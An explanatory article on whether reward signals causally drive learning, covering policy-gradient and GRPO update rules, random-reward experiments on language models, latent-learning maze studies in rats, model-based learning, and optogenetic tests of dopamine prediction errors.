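# Whether Reward Signals Must Causally Drive Learning in Reinforcement Learning Systems

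## What it means for a reward to cause learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more or less likely to do the same thing again. The term covers a branch of machine learning and a body of theory about animal behaviour, which have exchanged ideas since at least the early 1980s. Unlike a supervised learner, which is given the right answer to every example, a reinforcement learner gets a rating only for what it did, so it has to discover better behaviour by trying it.

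Most descriptions of reinforcement learning assume that the reward causes the learning, but some results seem to conflict with this. Rats have learned their way around mazes that held no food, and language models have improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Whether these results contradict the usual description depends on what it claims, and the learning rules are precise enough to settle much of that.

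### Agent, policy and update

The agent is whatever acts, such as a rat, a robot, or a program that plays a game. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The reward signal is the number the system receives as a score for what it did. The learning update is the change that a training algorithm then makes to the parameters, which changes the probabilities of future actions.

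Language models fit this scheme. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action as the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A complete answer is one rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and returns a single score, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

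A reward can cause learning through the update to a policy's parameters, even if the policy never receives the reward as input. In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for example, a language model does not receive its score as input. The training algorithm uses the score to update the model's parameters, and the model generates its next answer with the updated parameters.

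### The policy gradient

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of update rules under the name REINFORCE. For one parameter θ the rule is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(a)}{\partial\theta}$$

where *a* is the action the policy sampled, π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave it, *r* is the reward, *b* is a number known as the baseline, and α is a step size. The derivative on the right measures how the log-probability of the sampled action responds to a small increase in θ. In words: after each action, move the parameter so as to make that action more probable if the reward beat the baseline, and less probable if it fell short, in proportion to the gap. The gap between score and baseline is the advantage, and methods built on this rule go by the name of policy gradient methods.

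A single update of this kind can easily lower expected reward. But Williams proved that, with the same step size α for all parameters, the expected update equals α times the gradient of expected reward, which points in the direction in parameter space along which expected reward rises fastest. The learner needs no model of the task and never computes the gradient explicitly.

The theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action just sampled. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so whatever a change in θ adds to some it takes from others:

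$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(a)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_a\frac{\partial\pi(a)}{\partial\theta}=0$$

A baseline multiplies every term by the same number, so the sum is still zero and the average update doesn't change. The baseline affects only how widely individual updates scatter around that average. Williams noted that his theory gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, although practitioners generally believed that comparing rewards with a running average worked better.

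### Two actions and a coin

For example, a policy might have two actions, A and B, and a single parameter θ, the log-odds of A. It initially picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The derivative in Williams's rule is then 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 after A and −0.7 after B. The baseline is zero and the step size is one.

Suppose first that A always pays 1 and B always pays 0. On the 70% of trials with A, θ rises by 0.3. On trials with B, θ doesn't change because the reward is zero. The expected update is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and A becomes steadily more likely.

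Now let a fair coin decide the payment, whatever the action. Each trial that pays still moves the parameter, by +0.3 after A and by −0.7 after B. The average is

$$0.5\times\left[0.7\times 0.3+0.3\times(-0.7)\right]=0$$

Under the plain rule, being rewarded more often does not by itself produce a steady drift toward A. Clay and colleagues point out that a model samples its likely answers more often, so chance rewards them more often. The coin does reward A on 35% of trials and B on only 15%, but the update after a rewarded B is larger (0.7, compared with 0.3 for A), and 0.35 × 0.3 equals 0.15 × 0.7. The coin's rewards do not depend on the action, so their effects cancel on average for the same reason a baseline's do.

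Even when the average change is zero, the probability of choosing A can shift noticeably in a single run. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred trials in which only A is rewarded raise that probability from 0.7 to about 0.9. If a coin flip decides the reward instead, the probability ends between 0.63 and 0.76 in roughly two runs out of three. A single run that happens to drift upward could be mistaken for learning.

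If A is rewarded with probability $q_A$ and B with probability $q_B$, the expected update is 0.21 × ($q_A$ − $q_B$), so only the difference between the two probabilities matters. Rewarding both actions every time gives zero, as the coin does, and rewarding B every time but never A gives −0.21.

### Rewards measured against expectations

Language-model training often relies on a descendant of this rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method it replaced trained a second network, typically about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of *G* answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer *i* is

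$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

or, in words, how far the answer's score lies above the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage, including tokens in a passage of bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 64 answers with an even split, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With 63 right and one wrong, the wrong answer gets about −7.9. If all 64 have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing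 to the update. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division stays defined, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of the algorithm.

Random rewards can also drive GRPO updates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as a fair coin flip independent of both prompt and answer, and proves that the resulting advantages are symmetric around zero. Individual advantages are still large. For a group of eight answers, the paper's formula gives an average size of about 0.93, close to the value of 1 that a correct checker would produce on an evenly split group. Random rewards therefore push the probabilities of individual answers about as strongly as real rewards do, but in no consistent direction, at least until clipping introduces a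 bias. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how far an update may gain from changing the probability of a sampled token.

The full GRPO objective also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Once the model has moved, that penalty changes the parameters regardless of the rewards, so even in the algorithm as written, rewards do not cause all of the changes during a reinforcement learning run.

Theories of animal learning form the expectation differently. Their central quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give its temporal-difference form:

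$$\delta(t)=r(t)+\gamma\hat V(t+1)-\hat V(t)$$

$\hat V(t)$ is the learner's prediction, at time *t*, of all the reward still to come in the trial, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is the current reward plus the new prediction, minus the old one. A positive error raises the weights that produce the prediction, a negative error lowers them, and a zero error leaves them unchanged.

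Suppose γ is 1 and a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the light predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of +1 now occurs at the light. When the juice arrives as predicted, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error at the time it was expected is −1.

A reward can therefore arrive on time without causing learning. In blocking, for example, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, again followed by food. The rat still treats the light as a signal for food but learns next to nothing about the sound, even though food follows it on every trial. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to drive learning about the sound.

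### Influence, information and goal

The two-action example pulls apart three questions that the phrase "learning from reward" runs together.

A reward influences learning if changing the reward would change the update. On a trial where the policy chose A, a reward of 1 moves the parameter θ by 0.3, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. This is true whether only A is rewarded or a coin flip determines the reward.

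Whether a reward influences learning is separate from whether it carries information about the task, which depends on how the reward varies with behaviour. The coin influences learning but carries no information, since $q_A$ equals $q_B$. Conversely, a meter that records a reward for A and none for B is fully informative, but the policy learns nothing from it if the meter is disconnected from the update. Information must also be judged against a standard, such as which answer is correct. If A is correct and the experimenter rewards only B, the rewards track the actions perfectly but train the policy to choose the wrong answer.

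A third question, which the first two do not settle, is whether the trained agent pursues reward. If we train the policy until it picks A nine times in ten, stop the updates, and move the payment to B, it will still pick A nine times in ten. Reward shaped the policy's single parameter, but the policy has no representation of payment and no means of seeking it. When Williams writes that the objective of the system is to find the weights with the highest expected reward, he describes the search that training carries out, and the resulting network need not have that objective. A large network could in principle come to represent its reward and act to obtain it, but researchers disagree about how readily that happens.

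### Necessity and sufficiency

A reward is causally necessary for an instance of learning if, all else being equal, the learning would not have occurred without it. It is causally sufficient if supplying it in the same circumstances brings the learning about. Both properties depend on the outcome being measured and the circumstances. For example, a reward may be necessary for a change in the weights but not for a better test score, and it may be sufficient under one algorithm but not another.

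Some reward is necessary for the two-action policy with a zero baseline to change. A reward that favours A is sufficient to raise A's probability on average, provided that the update rule is REINFORCE and the policy still tries both actions. These conditions matter because the reward is only one part of the update. *DeepSeekMath* breaks the gradient of several training methods, including supervised fine-tuning, into three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns both into a coefficient for each token. If the coefficient is 1 for everything in the data, the result is plain imitation, which needs no reward. In an experiment that changes only the reward, the data and the algorithm can therefore still produce learning by themselves.

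A reward that isn't necessary for learning may also still contribute to it. If the data consist mostly of good behaviour and the reward favours good behaviour too, the agent still learns when the reward is removed, even though the reward may have been contributing before.

A correlation between reward and learning is not enough to answer either question, because learning can itself raise reward by improving the policy. For example, if the two-action policy is trained only to imitate recorded choices of A while the disconnected meter keeps running, average reward rises as the policy learns but plays no part in the learning.

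The same difficulty arises with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Schultz and colleagues describe recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice reward. Several days later they fired at the light instead, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. This matches the pattern of δ in the juice example. But Schultz and colleagues say that a brain that learns from such an error needs four things: a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction is changing, a place where the two are added, and delivery of the result in a form that controls plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons. Recordings can support the first three, but the fourth is a causal claim, and neurons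 that merely reported the error to some other system would produce the same recordings. Schultz and colleagues also cite interventions. Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons through an implanted electrode, amphetamine and cocaine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's influence on other neurons, and animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for a reward pellet. These results tie dopamine to reward-dependent learning in general, but none of the interventions changes only the brief error signal. A receptor blocker, for instance, could slow bar-pressing for reasons besides poorer learning.

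### Ways of interfering with a reward

Better evidence comes from changing the reward while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Experimenters have done this in seven main ways, which test different things.

- Withholding the reward tests necessity. If learning goes ahead anyway, that reward was not needed for it, though some other reward that nobody counted may have stood in. If behaviour does not improve, the learner may still have learned something it had no reason to show. Nor is zero always the absence of a signal. With the baseline fixed at 0.7, an unpaid trial moves θ by −0.21 after A and by +0.49 after B.

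- Inserting a reward, or an artificial copy of the brain's own error signal, at a moment when there would have been none tests sufficiency. A positive result shows that the signal can produce learning in that setting. Whether ordinary learning depends on the same signal is a question for withholding.

- Relocating the reward, to another place, time or action, shows whether behaviour follows it. During training a move from A to B turns the expected update from +0.21 into −0.21. After the weights are frozen the same move becomes a test of the finished agent: one that adapts must be using information about reward while it acts. Adapting still falls short of proof that reward is what the agent is after, since it may use payment merely as a clue to what the task now requires.

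- Falsifying the reward means giving the learner scores that are wrong for the task, for example by reversing them or by setting all of them to zero. If the resulting policy is still good, the information came from elsewhere, perhaps from the recorded behaviour it trained on or from a built-in preference of the algorithm. The result alone does not identify which.

- Randomising the reward keeps its influence and removes its information, which makes it the cleanest way to tell the two apart. In a research note of 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues observe that all policies look equally good under a random reward, so the true gradient is zero and performance averaged over repeated runs should stay flat. A consistent rise must then have its source in the algorithm, the starting model or the prompts. Repeated runs are essential here, given how far a single run can wander.

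- Computing the reward from the learner's own output removes the outside check. Suppose the two-action policy earns 1 whenever it makes its own most frequent choice. A is that choice, so the expected update is +0.21, exactly what a correct checker would give if A were right, and exactly the same if B were right. An improvement shows that training can proceed without an external verdict on each answer. It does not show that the reward brought in new knowledge of the task, because the gain depends on the learner's common answers being mostly correct already.

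- Holding the reward fixed while the context changes tests whether the reward alone determines what the agent learns. Blocking works this way: the same food follows the same sound, and the rat's earlier experience with the light decides whether the sound acquires any meaning. With language models, an experimenter can keep the scoring rule and change the instructions that surround the task. If the trained models then behave differently, the reward was not sufficient to fix the outcome, though it may have been necessary under every version of the instructions.

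## Rats that learned a maze without food

In the late 1920s, psychologists at Berkeley ran hungry rats through mazes with no food at the end. They wanted to know whether learning depends on reward as closely as the leading theory of the day implied.

### The law of effect

That theory came from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who worked largely with cats that had to escape from boxes. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, calls its standard form the law of effect. Under this law, when an animal responds to a situation in various ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

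This is close to what Williams's rule does to a policy, and in both cases the learner doesn't need to know why the response worked. Thorndike's animals acquired bonds between stimuli and responses, and reward stamped the bonds in. The psychologist Eliot Hearst stresses that the animals did not come to expect anything.

Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, under which a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation simply by occurring there often, and he argued that this law and the law of effect together explain all learning. A rat that improved without reward would therefore not have refuted his 1911 theory, provided it had made the right turns more often than the wrong ones. But Thorndike later gave exercise a very minor role, as Postman (1947) recounts in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, and Clark Hull put the law of effect at the centre of his own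 theory of learning, which was among the most ambitious of the period. Both men therefore relied on reward to explain nearly all learning.

The effect of a reward also depends on how soon it follows the action. Thorndike thought that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened a door one second later, but would almost certainly never form the habit if the door opened 500 seconds later. Hungry rats still have to be fed, so an experimenter who takes the food out of the maze relies on a delay of this kind to keep the later meal from acting as the reward.

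### Food withheld, then supplied

Blodgett (1929), in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats*, ran rats once a day through a maze of six units and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food in the goal box every time. A second group found the box empty for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. They found food in the box from the seventh day. A third group first found food there on the third day.

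The unfed rats' errors hardly fell while the box was empty, but dropped steeply in the days just after their first meal in the maze. Blodgett concluded that the rats had been learning all along without showing it, and called this latent learning.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that the rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days, while those that always found food made steadily fewer errors. Another Macmillan figure, *Latent learning of a maze*, shows that the group that first found food on day 11 performed as well on day 12 as the rats that had found it every day.

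The speed of the change is hard to reconcile with the law of effect. The rats found the food only at the end of their run on day 11, so the run on day 12 was the first it could influence. After that one meal, they did as well on day 12 as rats that had eaten in the maze eleven times. If the meal merely strengthened whatever the rats had just been doing, it should have strengthened the wrong turns of day 11 along with the right ones.

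Tolman inferred that the rats had learned the layout during the unfed days and began to use that knowledge once they had a reason to. His inference depends on distinguishing learning, a change in what the animal can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given run and what an error count measures. On Tolman's reading, errors would not have fallen so sharply without food, but the rats did not need food to acquire the knowledge that made the fall possible.

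The same data count against the opposite view, that reward hardly matters. Edwin Guthrie, another learning theorist, held that animals connect a situation with whatever they last did in it, and that reward matters only because it takes the animal out of the situation. In Blodgett's maze, doors closed behind the rats after each correct choice, which took them out of the situation whether or not there was food. Philip Jensen (1957) points out in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* that, on Guthrie's view, fed and unfed rats should have performed equally well, and they clearly did not.

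### What else could have been rewarding

Withholding food removes one reward, and defenders of the law of effect could look for others. At the end of each run, the experimenter lifted the rat out of the goal box and returned it to its home cage. If rats like leaving the maze, every unfed run ended in a small reward just after the last correct turn. Blind alleys are confining, so a rat may learn to avoid them as it avoids other unpleasant places. Exploring may also be satisfying in itself. The meal in the home cage is a much weaker candidate, because two hours is far longer than Thorndike thought a reward could be delayed and still affect learning.

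These replies are plausible, but they risk being circular. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to attain. Postman notes that this risk arises because experimenters could usually establish what satisfied an animal only in the course of a learning experiment. If any improvement without food counts as proof that something else was rewarding, no maze experiment could contradict the law of effect. The replies are worth little unless their proponents name the hidden reward and predict what happens without it.

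Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl offered a reply that did make commitments. They used Hull's framework, in which the tendency to make a response is the product of two quantities: habit strength, which learning builds up, and drive, such as hunger. During the unfed runs, they supposed, the correct turn gains slightly more habit strength than the turn into a blind alley. Finding food then attaches an extra, learned drive to the sights and smells of the maze, and this drive multiplies the small difference that already exists. Suppose the habit strengths are 0.30 and 0.25. With a drive of 1 the correct turn leads by 0.05, and with a drive of 3 it leads by 0.15. Errors drop abruptly although the rat has no map and the meal has taught it nothing new about the turns. (The arithmetic helps only if choices depend on the difference between the two tendencies, since multiplying both leaves their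 ratio unchanged.)

This account requires the unfed rats to have begun favouring the correct turns before the food appeared, and there is evidence that they had. Philip Jensen cites Reynolds's repetition of Blodgett's experiment, in which the learning did show up in improved performance, and other work in which rats came to avoid blind alleys after as little as fifteen minutes. Tolman and Honzik's never-fed group also improved slightly. The latent learning in these mazes was therefore probably always partly visible in the rats' behaviour.

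An experiment by Kenneth Spence, himself a prominent stimulus-response theorist, and Ronald Lippitt is harder to explain this way. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, twice a day to each side, and after every run put the rat into a living cage with other animals. Company may well have been a reward, and Thorndike lists it as one, but it followed runs to both arms equally. The rats had also practised both arms equally, so neither of his laws predicts a preference for either. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Multiplying two equal habits by the same stronger drive would leave them equal, so it cannot explain these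 preferences.

Experiments of this kind gave inconsistent results. Philip Jensen, writing after more than a hundred studies had been done, described the findings as highly contradictory when rats ran past food or water they did not yet need. Designs closer to Blodgett's gave more consistent results, but he thought they lacked a proper control group, because rats that find food from the first day differ from the others in hunger and handling as well as in reward.

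The design of his own experiments dealt with some of these problems. One group of rats explored the test maze without food for three hours on each of two days, while a control group spent the same time in a smaller maze. He then removed each rat from wherever it was, so that leaving the maze could not favour the correct route. When he later put food in the test maze and ran both groups, the rats that had explored it did better, at the 1% level of significance. This result counts against the idea that rats learn only from food or from removal, though avoidance of the blind alleys could still explain it.

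Two variations tested that possibility. In one, Jensen blocked the blind alleys during exploration and opened them for the test, and the advantage disappeared. In the other, he removed all the barriers, leaving a network of hexagons with many routes and no blind alleys. Exploration again brought no benefit. He concluded that the rats had mostly learned to avoid the blind alleys, whose cues lost their attraction with long exposure, and that a rat with a real map should have done better in the open network. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The experiment with blocked alleys involved only 21 rats, and Jensen conceded that its design was not clear. A map would also help less in the open network, because many routes led to the food.

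Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that many said the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories could not explain the results. Neither claim is right. The experiments are good evidence that food at the end of the maze was unnecessary for much of what the rats learned, but they do not rule out every other reward.

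### Learning which place leads where

Tolman proposed instead that a rat builds a "cognitive map", a set of expectations about what leads to what. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that he contrasted this with the view of the nervous system as a telephone switchboard that connects incoming stimuli to outgoing responses. Model-based reinforcement learning is a precise version of Tolman's idea. The learner estimates which state follows each action and uses those estimates to plan, whereas a model-free learner, such as Williams's, adjusts its actions or their values directly from reward.

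The model can be a table of probabilities. Let $\hat T(s,a,s')$ be the learner's estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. When the learner takes the action and arrives in *s′*, the state prediction error is

$$\delta_{\text{state}}=1-\hat T(s,a,s')$$

The state prediction error, $\delta_{\text{state}}$, is large if the arrival in $s'$ was unexpected and zero if the learner was certain of it. The learner then updates its estimates without using reward. It raises $\hat T(s,a,s')$ by $\eta\,\delta_{\text{state}}$, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and multiplies its estimates for the other possible next states by 1 − η so that the probabilities still sum to one.

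Suppose a maze has four states: a junction J, a passage A, a blind alley B and a goal box G. A left turn at J leads to A, which leads to G. A right turn leads to B, which leads only back to J. At first the rat does not know where a left turn leads, so it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. With a learning rate η of 0.5, its first left turn produces an error of 0.5 and raises the estimate for A to 0.75. The second produces an error of 0.25 and raises it to 0.875. After a few more runs the rat has nearly correct estimates for every turn, although it has never found food.

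A model-free learner that starts with all its values at zero learns nothing from the same runs. Every reward prediction error is zero because the rewards and predictions are all zero.

Suppose G now contains food worth 1, and on the day of the first meal the rat goes right, comes back, goes left and reaches the food. The model-based learner only has to record that G contains food. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step after the first, its table gives a left turn at J a value of 0.9 and a right turn, which takes two extra steps, a value of 0.729, so the learner goes left on its next run.

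The simplest temporal-difference learner is much slower. Its only error occurs at the last step, so it learns that going on from A is good but still has no preference at J. The value moves back only one step per run, so learning a maze of 14 units takes many runs. A policy-gradient learner that credits the whole run with the reward assigns credit at J immediately, but to both turns the rat made there. If the rat was equally likely to turn left or right, the two updates cancel exactly. Model-based learning therefore predicts the sudden improvement on day 12, but these two model-free learners do not.

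The table also accounts for the behavior of Spence and Lippitt's rats. Food is worth 1 and water 0 to a hungry rat, and the reverse is true for a thirsty one. With these values, the same table gives opposite choices without any further learning about the maze.

The model-based account of latent learning does not require a map in the stronger sense of a layout that allows new short cuts. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues reported that rats whose usual path was blocked could pick a new path towards the food, but Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* reports that several later studies failed to replicate this. A table of experienced transitions contains no information about a path the rat has never taken, so those failures do not count against the model-based account.

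A teaching signal, the state prediction error, still drives learning when there is no reward. Its size depends on how unlikely the rat thought an outcome was, regardless of how good the outcome is, so a dead end and a goal box produce the same error if the rat thought them equally unlikely. Reward matters later, when the learner has to decide which of the places it knows is worth going to.

### Two prediction errors in people

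Gläscher, Daw, Dayan and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for both errors in the human brain. Participants in a scanner moved through a small branching task in which each choice led to one of several next states with a fixed probability. In the first session they followed instructions about which way to go and won nothing. The experimenters then told them how much money each final state was worth and let them choose freely. Most chose the better option on their first free choice, before they had received any payment to learn from.

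Activity in two regions of the cortex, the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex, correlated with the state prediction error. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, correlated with the reward prediction error. This is latent learning in a setting where the experimenters controlled the route, and it suggests that the brain computes the two errors at least partly separately. But brain scans, like the dopamine recordings in monkeys, show correlation rather than causation. Later experiments that manipulated dopamine while rats learned relations between neutral cues also suggest that the division is less clear.

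## Switching dopamine on and off during learning

To test whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it, researchers have to change the activity of dopamine neurons and see whether learning changes too. For about fifteen years, neuroscientists have been able to switch these neurons on or off for a fraction of a second at a chosen point in a trial. The results make it very likely that a brief burst of dopamine can cause learning. Researchers still disagree about what animals learn from these bursts and how much of ordinary learning depends on them.

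### A signal that fits the theory

In the monkey recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague summarised, dopamine neurons came to fire in response to the light that predicted juice rather than the juice itself, and their firing dipped if the juice failed to come. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons showed this pattern.

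Later recordings mostly supported the theory. The burst grows with the size of an unexpected reward, as Nasser, Calu and colleagues report in *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017). In monkeys the response to a fully predicted reward disappears, but in mice it usually only shrinks. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, suggest that mice may judge time less precisely or have had less training, so the reward still surprises them a little. The paper also describes how the brain could do the subtraction in the error formula. Inhibitory neurons close to the dopamine neurons fire according to how much reward the animal expects, and experiments that manipulated these inhibitory neurons found that they subtract this expectation from the dopamine response.

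None of this shows that the burst changes what the animal does next time. Dopamine also affects movement, which is why people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, have trouble moving. Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, point out that a burst after an unexpected reward could therefore have two different effects. It could leave a lasting change in the connections between neurons, which learning requires, or briefly alter their activity and prompt the animal to act at once. An electrode beside the dopamine neurons would record the same burst in both cases.

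### Blocking in numbers

The best test of the theory uses blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a new cue because an older one already predicts the reward. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which two psychologists published in 1972, makes the reason exact. If $V_i$ is the strength with which cue *i* predicts the reward *r*, then after each trial every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha\left(r-\sum_j V_j\right)$$

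where α is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the cues present. The cues share one error, so what any of them gains depends on how much the others already predict.

Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts one food pellet, so the light has a strength of 1. The experimenter now adds a sound, which has a strength of 0, and still gives one pellet. The combined prediction is 1 + 0 = 1, which matches the reward, so the error is 0 and the sound never gains strength. A second rat hears the same sound with a light it has not seen before, so its first error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each cue gains 0.2 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and both approach a strength of 0.5. Both rats hear the sound before a pellet equally often, but only the second rat learns that the sound predicts food.

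Dopamine neurons behave in the same way. In a monkey experiment that Nasser and colleagues describe, one new picture appeared with a cue that already predicted juice, and another appeared with a new cue. When the experimenters later showed each picture alone, the neurons responded strongly to the picture that had come with the new cue but not to the blocked picture, which had come with the juice-predicting cue. The monkeys' behaviour followed the same pattern.

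This is still a correlation, and blocking has other possible explanations. According to the comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about the added cue but responds to it only weakly, because at the test it compares that cue with the stronger cue it was paired with. In some studies, animals began to respond to the blocked cue after experimenters repeatedly presented the older cue without reward, as this hypothesis predicts. The neurons' silence at the test could then reflect the comparison rather than what happened in training. Terao and Mizunami (2017) study the same question in crickets in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, and they also caution that other theories can account for blocking.

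Blocking suits an intervention because the theory predicts zero error and no learning about the added cue. If dopamine carries the error, an artificial burst when the error would otherwise be zero should make the animal learn about that cue.

### Adding an error where there should be none

Optogenetics can target dopamine neurons, whereas electrical stimulation is too crude for this test because it excites every kind of neuron near the electrode. Experimenters inject the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, with a virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive channel. The animals are bred so that only cells with the machinery for making dopamine switch the gene on. Blue light from an implanted fibre then opens the channels and makes those cells fire. A different light-sensitive protein lets experimenters silence the cells instead.

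Steinberg and colleagues (2013) applied this method to blocking in rats. The rats first learned that a cue signalled food. The experimenters then added a new cue, gave the same food, and activated the rats' dopamine neurons while they received the food. One control group received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive channels, and another had the channels but received the stimulation between trials. In a later test without light or food, the rats whose dopamine neurons had been activated during the food responded more to the added cue than the controls did.

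The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why this fits the theory. If the burst adds 1 to an error of 0, the new cue gains 0.2 on the first trial and then smaller amounts until the two cues together predict 2. The rats were tested without stimulation, so the burst can't have produced the responses by exciting them at that moment. Nasser and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the comparator reading of the dopamine response, since a signal that only reflected a comparison at the test should not cause learning in training.

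But the same arithmetic would apply if the experimenters had given two pellets. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that increasing the reward is known to overcome blocking, so we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the burst acted as an error or as extra food, from which the rats' brains then computed an error. Dopamine caused the learning in both cases, but it would enter the calculation at a different stage.

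Steinberg and colleagues also tried to prevent unlearning. A rat that expects sucrose and gets none has an error of −1, and over repeated trials it stops looking for the sucrose. If an artificial dopamine burst adds 1 at the moment the sucrose is due, the error returns to zero and the rat should keep responding. The experimenters replaced the sucrose with water in one version and left it out in another. Long and Masmanidis report that stimulation slowed the decline in reward-seeking in both. This is weaker evidence than the blocking result, since the rats may have kept coming simply because the stimulation was itself rewarding.

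Mice will work to have their dopamine neurons activated. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) gave mice a single 200-millisecond pulse of light each time they poked their noses into one of two holes. The pulse was about as long as a natural dopamine burst, and no food or water came with it. Four mice with a light-sensitive channel in most of the dopamine neurons near the injection came to prefer the hole that produced the light. Four mice with the channel in only about 17% of those neurons showed no clear preference, and neither did seven that had not received the virus used to deliver the channel.

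Since dopamine also makes mice more active, Kim and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that each pulse merely made them poke more. The mice did not poke the other hole more often. They also kept favouring the formerly active hole for the first few days after the experimenters turned the light off, which a temporary burst of energy can't explain.

Other evidence suggests how a dopamine burst might change the brain. One condition Schultz, Dayan and Montague set for a teaching signal was that it should control the strengthening and weakening of connections. Long and Masmanidis describe an experiment on the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, in which the points of contact on certain neurons grew only if dopamine arrived within two seconds after an incoming signal. A burst that reaches many neurons could therefore strengthen only the connections that were active just before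 the reward.

### Taking the signal away

If dopamine signals both positive and negative errors, briefly silencing dopamine neurons should act as a negative error. Chang and colleagues (2016) tested this with a procedure called over-expectation. A rat learns separately that a light and a sound each predict one pellet. When both come on together, it expects two. If only one pellet arrives, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and both cues weaken until each predicts about half a pellet.

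Chang and colleagues prevented this natural error by giving the rats the two pellets they expected, but briefly silenced the dopamine neurons as the food arrived. In a later test, the rats responded less to both cues, much as they would have if a pellet had been missing. Although this experiment switches neurons off, it is another test of sufficiency. According to the theory, the dopamine neurons had nothing to signal at that moment, so the experimenters added an artificial negative teaching signal rather than removing a natural one.

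To test whether dopamine bursts are necessary for learning, experimenters must suppress a burst that would otherwise occur. Maes and colleagues (2020) did this using second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue because it is paired with another cue that already predicts food. Their rats learned that a tone predicted food, and then that a light came before the tone. The theory places the prediction error at the start of the tone. The light predicts nothing yet and the tone predicts a reward of 1, so with no discounting the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons across the change from light to tone. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (2021) reports that this reduced the light's later ability to make the rats look for food.

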